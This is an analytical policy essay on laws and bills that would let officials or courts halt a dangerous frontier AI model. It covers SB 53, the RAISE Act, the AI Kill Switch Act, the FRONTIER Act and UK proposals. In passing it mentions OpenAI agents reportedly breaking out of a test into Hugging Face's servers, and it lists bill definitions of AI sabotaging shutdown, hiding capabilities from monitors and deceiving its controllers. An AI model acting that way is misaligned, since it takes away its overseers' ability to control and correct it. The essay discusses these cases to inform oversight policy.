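Outsiders had one possible way to intervene. To keep the attorneys general of California and Delaware from opposing the conversion of its business into a more conventional company, OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that its Safety and Security Committee would keep the authority to halt a release. The committee is part of the non-profit foundation that oversees the business. If OpenAI abolished the committee or ignored its decision, the attorneys general could plausibly go to court. But they could not make the committee vote to stop a model, so if it had reviewed and approved GPT-6.1 Astra, the agreement would have given them little to enforce.

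Shareholders may become a second group with a claim, because both companies are considering selling shares to the public. If a company tells investors it will let evaluators publish freely and then doesn't, the investors could sue it for misleading them. They would have to show that the false statement cost them money, and the usual result is compensation years later. The Federal Trade Commission could also act, within the limits already described for the White House Accord.

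### How the state laws turn promises into duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law therefore makes a company's promises binding, at least while they are in its framework.

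The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. The state's emergency services office receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal deployment. The definition of an incident mostly covers events involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk coming true, so a developer might not have to report a hack that injured nobody.

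In the virus example, if the developer promised in its framework not to release a model with that ability, releasing it breaks the law, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If the framework allows the release with certain safeguards, and the developer has installed them, there may be no violation. The developer could also weaken the framework first, as Anthropic did with its own policy. It would then have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

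Only the attorney general can seek these fines, not victims or evaluators, although an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue over the retaliation. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. A bad report from an outside evaluator has no automatic effect, but it might lead the attorney general to investigate or show that the developer violated SB 53 by publishing a misleading assessment.

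New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now resembles SB 53. It covers developers of the same size, requires them to follow a published framework, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue under the act, and it doesn't require an outside audit.

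Both states had considered much stricter bills. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December.

| | Main test for coverage | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Yes | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
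| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million for most duties | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE as amended | Over 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

The ban in the first two bills would have let a judge stop a release. SB 1047 would have barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The attorney general could have sought an injunction (a court order to act or stop acting) before anyone was hurt. The bill would also have required annual independent audits and the ability to shut a model down. Auditors could not have stopped a developer on their own, but an unfavorable audit would have been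 useful evidence in seeking an injunction.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Developers also complained that nobody knew what "unreasonable" risk meant for such a new technology. Supporters replied that courts routinely apply reasonableness standards, including to novel products. They had a point, but a judge would have had to decide within days, while experts disagreed about a model few of them had seen.

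A court might be able to halt a release under the laws that survived, but only in a narrow case. California's general law on unfair competition lets the attorney general seek an injunction against unlawful business practices, and New York has a similar power over persistent illegality in business. If a developer released models without the required reports, a judge might conceivably order it to hold the next model until the report was ready. The developer would argue that the legislature chose fines as the remedy. Even a successful case would delay the release only until the developer published its report, however alarming the contents.

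Illinois' SB 315 broadly follows the same approach but adds an independent audit of large developers, which California removed. Such an audit compares what a company does with what it said it would do. It should catch a developer that promises monthly tests but runs them twice a year. It is less likely to catch one whose promises are too weak, because a company can fully comply with a poor framework. As in the other states, public officials enforce the law, and the auditor can only report.

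California's SB 813 relies on incentives instead. As introduced in 2025, it let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models against safety standards. Applying was voluntary, and a certified developer gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries the model caused. If a verifier found a serious fault, it could revoke the certificate. The developer would then lose its defence but could keep selling the model. Legislators later amended the bill, so the final act may treat the defence differently.

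This design would give a private body more influence than METR has now, because the body's decision would affect how much a developer might have to pay. The weakness is that developers can choose among verifiers that compete for customers, so the state would have to be willing to remove approval from a lenient one. The defence could also do harm if the standards were poor, since injured people would lose a claim without gaining any safety.

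AB 1405, also from California, would regulate auditors. Under the 2025 draft, anyone would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out an AI audit required by state law, and the public could report auditors' misconduct to that agency. This could keep out a few fraudulent auditors. But the draft gives auditors no power over developers, so a damning audit report would have legal effect only if another law gave it one.

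### When the developer pays the auditor

The familiar objection to private auditing is that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A harsh report on Claude could presumably make it harder for Accenture's staff to sell it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

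Defenders of the arrangement can point to financial auditing, where companies have always paid their own auditors and investors still find the audited accounts useful. But financial auditing relies on extensive regulation. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and banned those auditors from selling many other services to the same clients. AI auditing has no rules as strong yet, although AB 1405 is a small step towards them.

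Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there hired their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories later polluted less. Smokestack emissions are easier to measure than an AI model's tendencies, but a state could copy the method by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself.

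METR tries to stay independent of developers by relying mostly on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees, though it does accept free use of the companies' models. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Few evaluators could do the same, and a charity can't easily audit every large developer every year. The footnote in METR's Hugging Face report suggests that money was not the main pressure. It needs access, which a developer can withhold even from an evaluator it has never paid. A legal right to access would probably do more for such a group's independence than additional donations would.

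### Whether Washington could override the states

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. Developers argue for preemption on the grounds that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and contradictory, and that a model released in one state is released in all of them. President Trump agrees, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to look at withholding some federal money from states whose AI laws those officials considered burdensome.

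But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and there is no federal statute on frontier model safety for SB 53 to conflict with. The task force might argue that California unlawfully burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by upholding a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Developers could also claim that mandatory reports violate their freedom of speech, which may be the more promising argument.

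Congress is the larger threat to these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so preempting state laws without adding federal rules was very unpopular then. Members have since tried to combine preemption with federal safety rules, as in the FRONTIER Act. The states' defenders reply that a patchwork of conflicting state laws is mostly hypothetical so far. The New York and California laws are similar enough that one compliance team could handle both, and SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident reporting system in place of its own.

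The effect of preemption on the power to stop a dangerous model depends on what replaces the state laws. If SB 53 and RAISE were abolished, the public would lose a good deal of information and the attorneys general would lose some useful grounds to sue. Very little power to halt a release would be lost, because the states had already given most of it up. A federal act that let officials ask a judge to block a model, as the Washington Examiner article says Obernolte and Trahan's bill would, might give officials more power than they have now. If an act only banned state laws, developers' promises would return to roughly the position they were in before 2026, and only the companies themselves could enforce them.

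## Proposed laws that would create a power to stop

By early December 2026, neither Parliament nor Congress had passed a law that lets an official stop a frontier model simply because it is dangerous. Several proposals would do this, but none is close to becoming law. The British ones are committee recommendations and a backbench bill, and the American bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The proposals differ on whether something has to go wrong before anyone can act.

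### The Commons committee's regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November. The MPs object that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI early access to models, make companies disclose incidents, or ensure that anyone acts when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law. A company could therefore make this promise in good faith and still release a model that another would have held back. Former employees also said that commercial pressures, contracts and financial disincentives discourage staff from raising concerns.

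The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, which would create a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit deployment. It could also suspend a service if the developer can't control the risks. The power over testing is unusual, and it is useful because the damage at Hugging Face in July came from a test.

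Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Suppose a developer clears a chatbot in March, then in June lets it order from laboratory suppliers. The model is the same, but its use has changed, so the regulator could reassess it and suspend the service if necessary.

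This would seem to put much of the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator would not always have to show that a model was dangerous, because the developer's failure to show that it was safe might be enough. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so the result would depend on how much risk the law accepts. The committee wants ministers to set that limit. If they didn't, the regulator would have to set one during its first dispute with a developer.

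The next session will probably begin in 2027, and a bill of this size often takes most of a year to pass. So even if ministers agreed now, the regulator might not have its powers until 2028.

### The human rights committee and the government

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for a broader AI bill, less focused on frontier models. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a single statutory body that would oversee AI companies, set codes of practice and impose sanctions. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, and the law would ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques.

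The committee complained that regulators can't prevent the release of a dangerous system, so it presumably wants the new body to have that power. But a single regulator for all of AI would need different experts for biased recruitment software than for a model that can design viruses, and it would handle far more cases involving the software.

The UK government has already rejected one proposed power to stop AI systems. In May, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported the idea and that the government had not endorsed it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play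 Catch Up* later described the government as having rejected a kill switch.

By 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, sounded much more worried. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the world was approaching a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He hopes to agree the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027.

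Stepping in could mean a power to stop models, but the compact is a year away and may not be binding. For now, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so testing remains voluntary. The Commons committee had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so an answer is due in mid-January.

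### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would let the government order a shutdown after an accident. The text Lieu posted, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Officials could revise these definitions every year.

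Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off a user, stop the model answering, or shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and the government could issue an emergency order once it had determined that one had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
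- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires harm. Read literally, the others could cover minor misbehaviour, such as a coding agent that hides a mistake from the software monitoring it. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so officials shouldn't shut down a whole model over minor misbehaviour. But they would have a lot of discretion.

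But the bill would let Homeland Security issue an emergency order only after an incident had occurred. If CAISI found that a chatbot could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, that finding alone would not be enough. The bill mentions measures for a "credible risk" only among the capabilities that officials should consider making companies build.

Under the text of the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary would decide whether to issue the order, acting through the director of CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. News accounts describe this differently. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) attributes the power to the department, while CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act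 is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, attributes it to CISA.

Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns about $55 million a day, so it could in theory keep a popular model online and pay the fine. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a judge is much riskier than defying the original order.

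The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This procedure is clearer than the one Anthropic had in June, although the bill sets no deadline for the judges.

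The bill might not cover the accident that its supporters cite most, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults). The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents left that environment when they entered another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would surely rely on that phrase.

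The timing may explain the mismatch. Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the drafters were probably not thinking of an escape from a test.

The revenue rule may leave another gap, because the $500 million has to come from "such technology", which could mean either the particular model or all of a company's large models. Under the first reading, a model launched in March would not be covered until the following January and an unreleased one would never be covered, but under the second, both would be covered from the start. The definitions are open to revision, so officials might be able to settle the question.

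The bill is with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

### Is a shutdown mechanism a security risk?

CyberScoop's article argues that a mandatory kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a flaw in the access system within a year. The article concedes that the chip put secrecy at risk, whereas a kill switch threatens availability. But it argues that banks, power grids and water systems will come to depend on AI agents, so an attacker who could turn the agents off could do great damage.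 It adds that foreign governments might avoid American models that Washington can order shut off.

In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Lieu calls it "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch and that the government have clear authority to use it. That doesn't answer the security objection, but the bill's design partly does. The Clipper Chip gave outsiders a way in, but under this bill the company would operate the switch and the government would have no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

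Developers can already switch off hosted models, as Anthropic did within hours in June, so an attacker who seizes a developer's control systems could cause an outage even without the bill. The bill would make the mechanism compulsory and somewhat more standardised, which might help an attacker a little. Dependence on the models seems a more serious worry, because even a justified order could take a hospital's software offline. The bill requires officials to consider this danger and suggests moving essential services to a backup or an earlier model. But a backup made from an earlier version of the same model may have the same fault.

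### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would allow the government to act before an accident. Under the July version, the Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A bad test result could therefore be enough for the secretary to act, including by halting a training run. No other American bill with an emergency power covers as many stages.

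The US House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves unclear when a risk counts as imminent. For example, if an unfinished model can already design a dangerous virus and its developer plans to release it in six months, Commerce could argue that the risk is present because someone might steal the weights. The developer could reply that nobody outside the company can use the model yet.

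The secretary could quickly issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, a provisional order would last about 45 days, and a final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed an order could face up to ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. The threat of prison would probably worry executives more than the Kill Switch Act's larger fine.

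The bill would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of enforcement. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the bill excludes CAISI from enforcement. He also objects that, because the bill would override state laws, nobody else could step in if the under secretary took no interest.

Trahan's rewritten version would keep state laws that offer more protection, according to a summary she released on 19 November. She had not published the new text a week later, Broadband Breakfast reports.

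### The Risk Evaluation Act: testing as a condition of release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already has experts who can do classified work. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over materials, including model weights, on request.

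No developer could deploy such a model without taking part in the testing, and breaking this rule would cost at least $1 million a day. The ban would cover publishing the weights as well as selling access. But the model would not have to pass the tests. Even if they showed that it could help a novice make a nerve agent, the Energy secretary could not stop a developer that had cooperated fully from releasing it.

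The bill would therefore mainly give the government the power to access a model, with a ban on release as the penalty for refusing. That would still be a large improvement on voluntary agreements, because the government would no longer need the developer's consent. The Energy Department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and that system could include a veto. But the bill has not become law, and like the House bills it lapses on 3 January.

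### Bans on superintelligence

Campaigners in both countries want to ban superintelligence outright. Sobel introduced the British ban in September 2026 as a private member's bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

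A person who deliberately tried to develop such a system, or recklessly risked developing one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. After a conviction, the court would have to order the relevant model weights to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone had built a superintelligence. For the recklessness offence, the bill presumes a substantial risk if the developer's work materially improved any of four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction.

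New frontier models keep getting better at hacking, so this presumption would apply to nearly every leading developer. The prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have thought harder about the risk or stopped, but breaking safety rules set by ministers would usually be enough.

The offence of deliberate development is also very broad, because it includes work designed to improve one of the four skills. A British security company that trained a model to break into networks on its own might be committing it, even if the purpose was to help clients fix the weaknesses, because good intentions are not a defence.

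The bill separately bans automated AI research, with the same penalties. A company could avoid this offence by having a person approve the objectives and methods before each important stage. The ban would most obviously apply to Google DeepMind in London, which could also move the work abroad.

The bill's second reading was scheduled for 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, which this one lacks, and Mondaq thought it unlikely to get much further. The draft also needs corrections. For example, the clause that sets the penalty for ignoring the safety rules refers to the wrong subsection.

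In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban AI "superintelligence". It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Mondaq reports that the bill would pause AI development more generally until the country has safety regulations.

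A summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. The first part of that definition is much broader than the British one. Current models already beat most people at many intellectual tasks, so a court would have to decide which people and which tasks count. The ban has little chance of passing the current Congress, and President Trump would almost certainly veto it if the next one passed it.

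### Who has to prove what

| Proposal | What triggers it | Stage | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee's regulator | Risks the developer can't control | Training, testing, release and afterwards | Developer substantiates its safety claims |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Mostly after release | Homeland Security determines that an incident occurred |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use, release and afterwards | Commerce secretary makes a written finding |
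| Risk Evaluation Act | Failure to take part in federal tests | Release | Government shows that the developer didn't take part |
| UK superintelligence ban | Deliberate or reckless development, or deployment | Training onwards | Prosecutor proves the offence, with help from a presumption |
| US superintelligence ban | A system that meets the definition | Training onwards | Depends on the final text |

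The burden of proof makes the most difference when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Testers of OpenAI's Astra reportedly could not say whether it was safe. The Kill Switch Act would have left it online because no incident had occurred. The Commerce secretary could hardly have called the risk imminent under the FRONTIER Act without better evidence. The Risk Evaluation Act would have let OpenAI release Astra after cooperating with the tests. The regulator proposed by the Commons committee might have held it back until OpenAI made a convincing case that it was safe.

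Such cases may become common as models get better at recognising tests, which favours the committee's approach. However, the regulator would sometimes hold back a harmless model for months because the science of testing was immature. Such delays seem acceptable for a few of the most capable models, but not for AI products in general.

### Learning of a dangerous training run

An authority cannot use a power to pause training if it doesn't know that the training is happening, but large runs are hard to hide completely. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, using chips that can each do 10^15 a second and spend 40 per cent of their time on useful work. It needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds), or about 32,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 150,000 British homes. Newer chips reduce these numbers, but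 an electricity company or cloud provider would still notice.

ControlAI's draft builds on this by requiring large suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers, how much computing each one receives and, if known, what it is for. Suppliers of any size would also have to report suspicions that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks report possible money laundering. This could work fairly well for a developer that rents its computers, but it would work less well for a company with its own data centres, which would have to report suspicions about itself.

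A large electricity bill doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the same chips could be used to answer customers' questions. Some dangerous improvements also need far less computing, such as training a finished model further on hacking problems or distilling a larger model into a smaller one. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with further training by adding the computing it uses to the original total. Neither that bill's threshold nor a supplier's register would catch every small, specialised model.

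An authority would need information from inside the company to judge the danger. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of certain incidents even if nobody was hurt, including theft of the weights, deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls, and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, argues that this would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. If so, OpenAI might have had a legal duty to report the Hugging Face attack to officials. The commentary also notes that the government would learn about much more than it could act on.

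Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. The authority could learn of a dangerous ability earlier by requiring tests at set points during training, or by relying on employees to report it. The Commons committee wants independent access to models, reports of near misses and protected channels for whistleblowers, and these would work best together. Officials could use a supplier's register to decide which company to visit, then examine the unfinished model to judge whether it is a concern. An employee could tell them if the company had skipped a test.

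These rules would also improve oversight of models that never go on sale. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view, as well as public releases.

### A British order against an American model

A British order could not easily halt a training run in Texas, because an American court would be very unlikely to enforce it. ControlAI's draft partly reflects this limit, since its stated purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligence *within the United Kingdom*.

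An order could do more once the company wanted to serve British customers. The regulator could forbid the service, fine the company's British subsidiary, and prevent banks and public bodies from using the model. If the company still refused to comply, a court might order internet providers to block its website. Some people would get around the block, but most businesses would not. Someone abroad could still use a very capable hacking model to attack British hospitals, so an order would reduce the danger from users in Britain but do little about users elsewhere.

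Sobel's May amendment would have given ministers control over computers in Britain. Data centres would have had to install equipment for shutting down AI systems and practise using it, Computer Weekly reports. The operator could have challenged a shutdown order in the High Court, and would have had to add safeguards before reopening. This power would help if a rogue agent were running in a British data centre, such as one near Slough. But if the same model also ran in Dublin, outside ministers' control, the developer could probably move the work there within minutes.

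Mondaq argues that a kill switch can work only with international agreement. That seems true of halting a foreign training run, but not of suspending a service, since Italy interrupted ChatGPT on its own in 2023. The threat of suspension might persuade an American developer to give AISI early access, but probably not to abandon a model it could sell everywhere else.

### A model that anyone can download

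Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order against the developer achieves very little. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Running it quickly requires a server with several expensive chips, which many universities and companies have. Some useful open-weight models run on a laptop.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so their developers are unlikely to obey a British regulator even before they release a model. After release, the regulator could order British websites to remove the model's files and British cloud companies to stop running it. Parliament could even make it a crime to possess a particular model. These measures would discourage law-abiding businesses from using the model and might deprive some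 criminals of computing power, but they wouldn't remove copies held abroad.

The United States has a similar problem. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips and large data centres are the obvious candidates. Controlling them would limit how many copies of a model someone could run at once, but would hardly affect a person who needed only one.

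The Commons committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap and wants stronger safeguards for it. There is a good case for requiring approval before developers publish a model's weights, even if other models can launch without it. A regulator that wrongly allows a hosted model can correct its mistake the next day, but it can't reverse the publication of weights. Supporters of open models answer that publication lets outsiders study a model and keeps a few large companies from controlling the technology. Both benefits are real, but testing would delay them by a few weeks and do much less harm than a ban.

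Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let people publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. It's hard to see a way around this. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act have already called it a threat to open source because officials could one day change its thresholds, so a bill that dealt with open weights directly would face much stronger opposition.

Open-weight models also limit how long an order against a hosted model stays useful. AISI estimated in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, Hedlin reports. If a regulator had stopped a closed model that month because of its hacking ability, anyone might have been able to download a comparable one by the following February. Hospitals and banks would have had about half a year to fix the weaknesses such a model could find.

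## Should the body that tests a model also be able to stop it?

The body that tests a model probably should not also be able to stop it, at least while the tests are as immature as they are now. But the tester needs a legal right to see the model, and the body that can stop a release should have to respond to the tester's findings within days. The EU keeps testing and enforcement together in the AI Office, while the Commons committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. In the United States, CAISI assesses models, but BIS issued the June order.

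AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs on 13 October that the institute does not certify models or say yes or no to any of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

### One body: expertise, access and speed

The people who find a dangerous ability usually understand it best. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) records a petition asking Parliament to let AISI block threatening models, partly to use the expertise it already has. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two former government AI officials and a colleague, notes that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work for private companies. A separate regulator would have to hire from the same small pool. If it failed to hire them, it would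 either copy the tester's conclusions, making the separation a formality, or misunderstand them.

But deciding whether to stop a model also requires weighing, for example, a hospital's need for it against the chance that it helps a hacker. Specialists in breaking safeguards have no particular training in that.

A body that can refuse a release can demand access to the model in return for permission. This is a good reason to give testers a right of access, but not necessarily a power to stop models. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, can issue subpoenas and inspect wreckage but can't ground aircraft. Parliament could give AISI a similar right to inspect models.

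One argument for letting the body that tests a model also stop it is speed, since it wouldn't have to explain its findings to another body before anyone acts. Evidence from aviation supports this only modestly. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft the next day, when the NTSB, a separate body, had barely begun its investigation. The FAA was slower in a case where it had done the analysis itself. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA left the aircraft flying until 13 March 2019, three days after a second crash. It had also certified the aircraft as safe, which may have made it harder for the agency to admit a mistake.

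Combining testing and enforcement in one body works better when the test is simple. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of the American road safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The regulator can also order recalls. Manufacturers know in advance what the crash test measures and what counts as failing, so it matters less that the same agency runs the test and enforces the result.

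### Two bodies: candour, politics and fairness

The main argument for separation is that developers will tell a tester less if the tester can punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended putting AISI on a statutory footing, but warned that AISI would lose its trusted position with industry if it became a regulator.

Aviation offers good evidence for separating the two roles. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but pilots distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has since received more than two million. However, the FAA also agreed to waive some penalties for pilots who promptly reported accidental violations. Separation was therefore only part of the solution, and an AI regulator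 that both tests models and can stop them could offer developers similar protection.

The evidence from AI is mixed. Companies do try to fix the faults that AISI reports to them, which fits the candour argument. But AISI's inability to punish anyone didn't protect its access in September. A tester that depends on companies' goodwill may also soften its reports. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, whether or not the tester could stop a model.

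Another argument for two bodies is that tests can't settle how much risk is acceptable. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made "who decides what 'safe AI' means" one of its criteria for judging new legislation. If testers decided this instead of ministers, they might be tempted to adjust their findings to fit the decision they wanted, or outsiders might suspect them of it.

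But a tester can come under political pressure even if it has no power to stop models. The Associated Press reported in November that officials had recently asked staff at CAISI (now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared the administration might mute findings to please the industry, while others hoped closer ties to the White House would bring the centre attention and money. Nobody has shown that officials changed a finding. Still, a small advisory body is easy to silence, and a legal duty to publish would probably protect its research better than a separate regulator would.

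Formal independence is also harder to arrange in the United States than it used to be. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a new federal agency, preferably with five members and some insulation from political pressure. Sunstein doubts that the Supreme Court would now let Congress restrict the president's power to remove its members. The president could publicly promise not to remove members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

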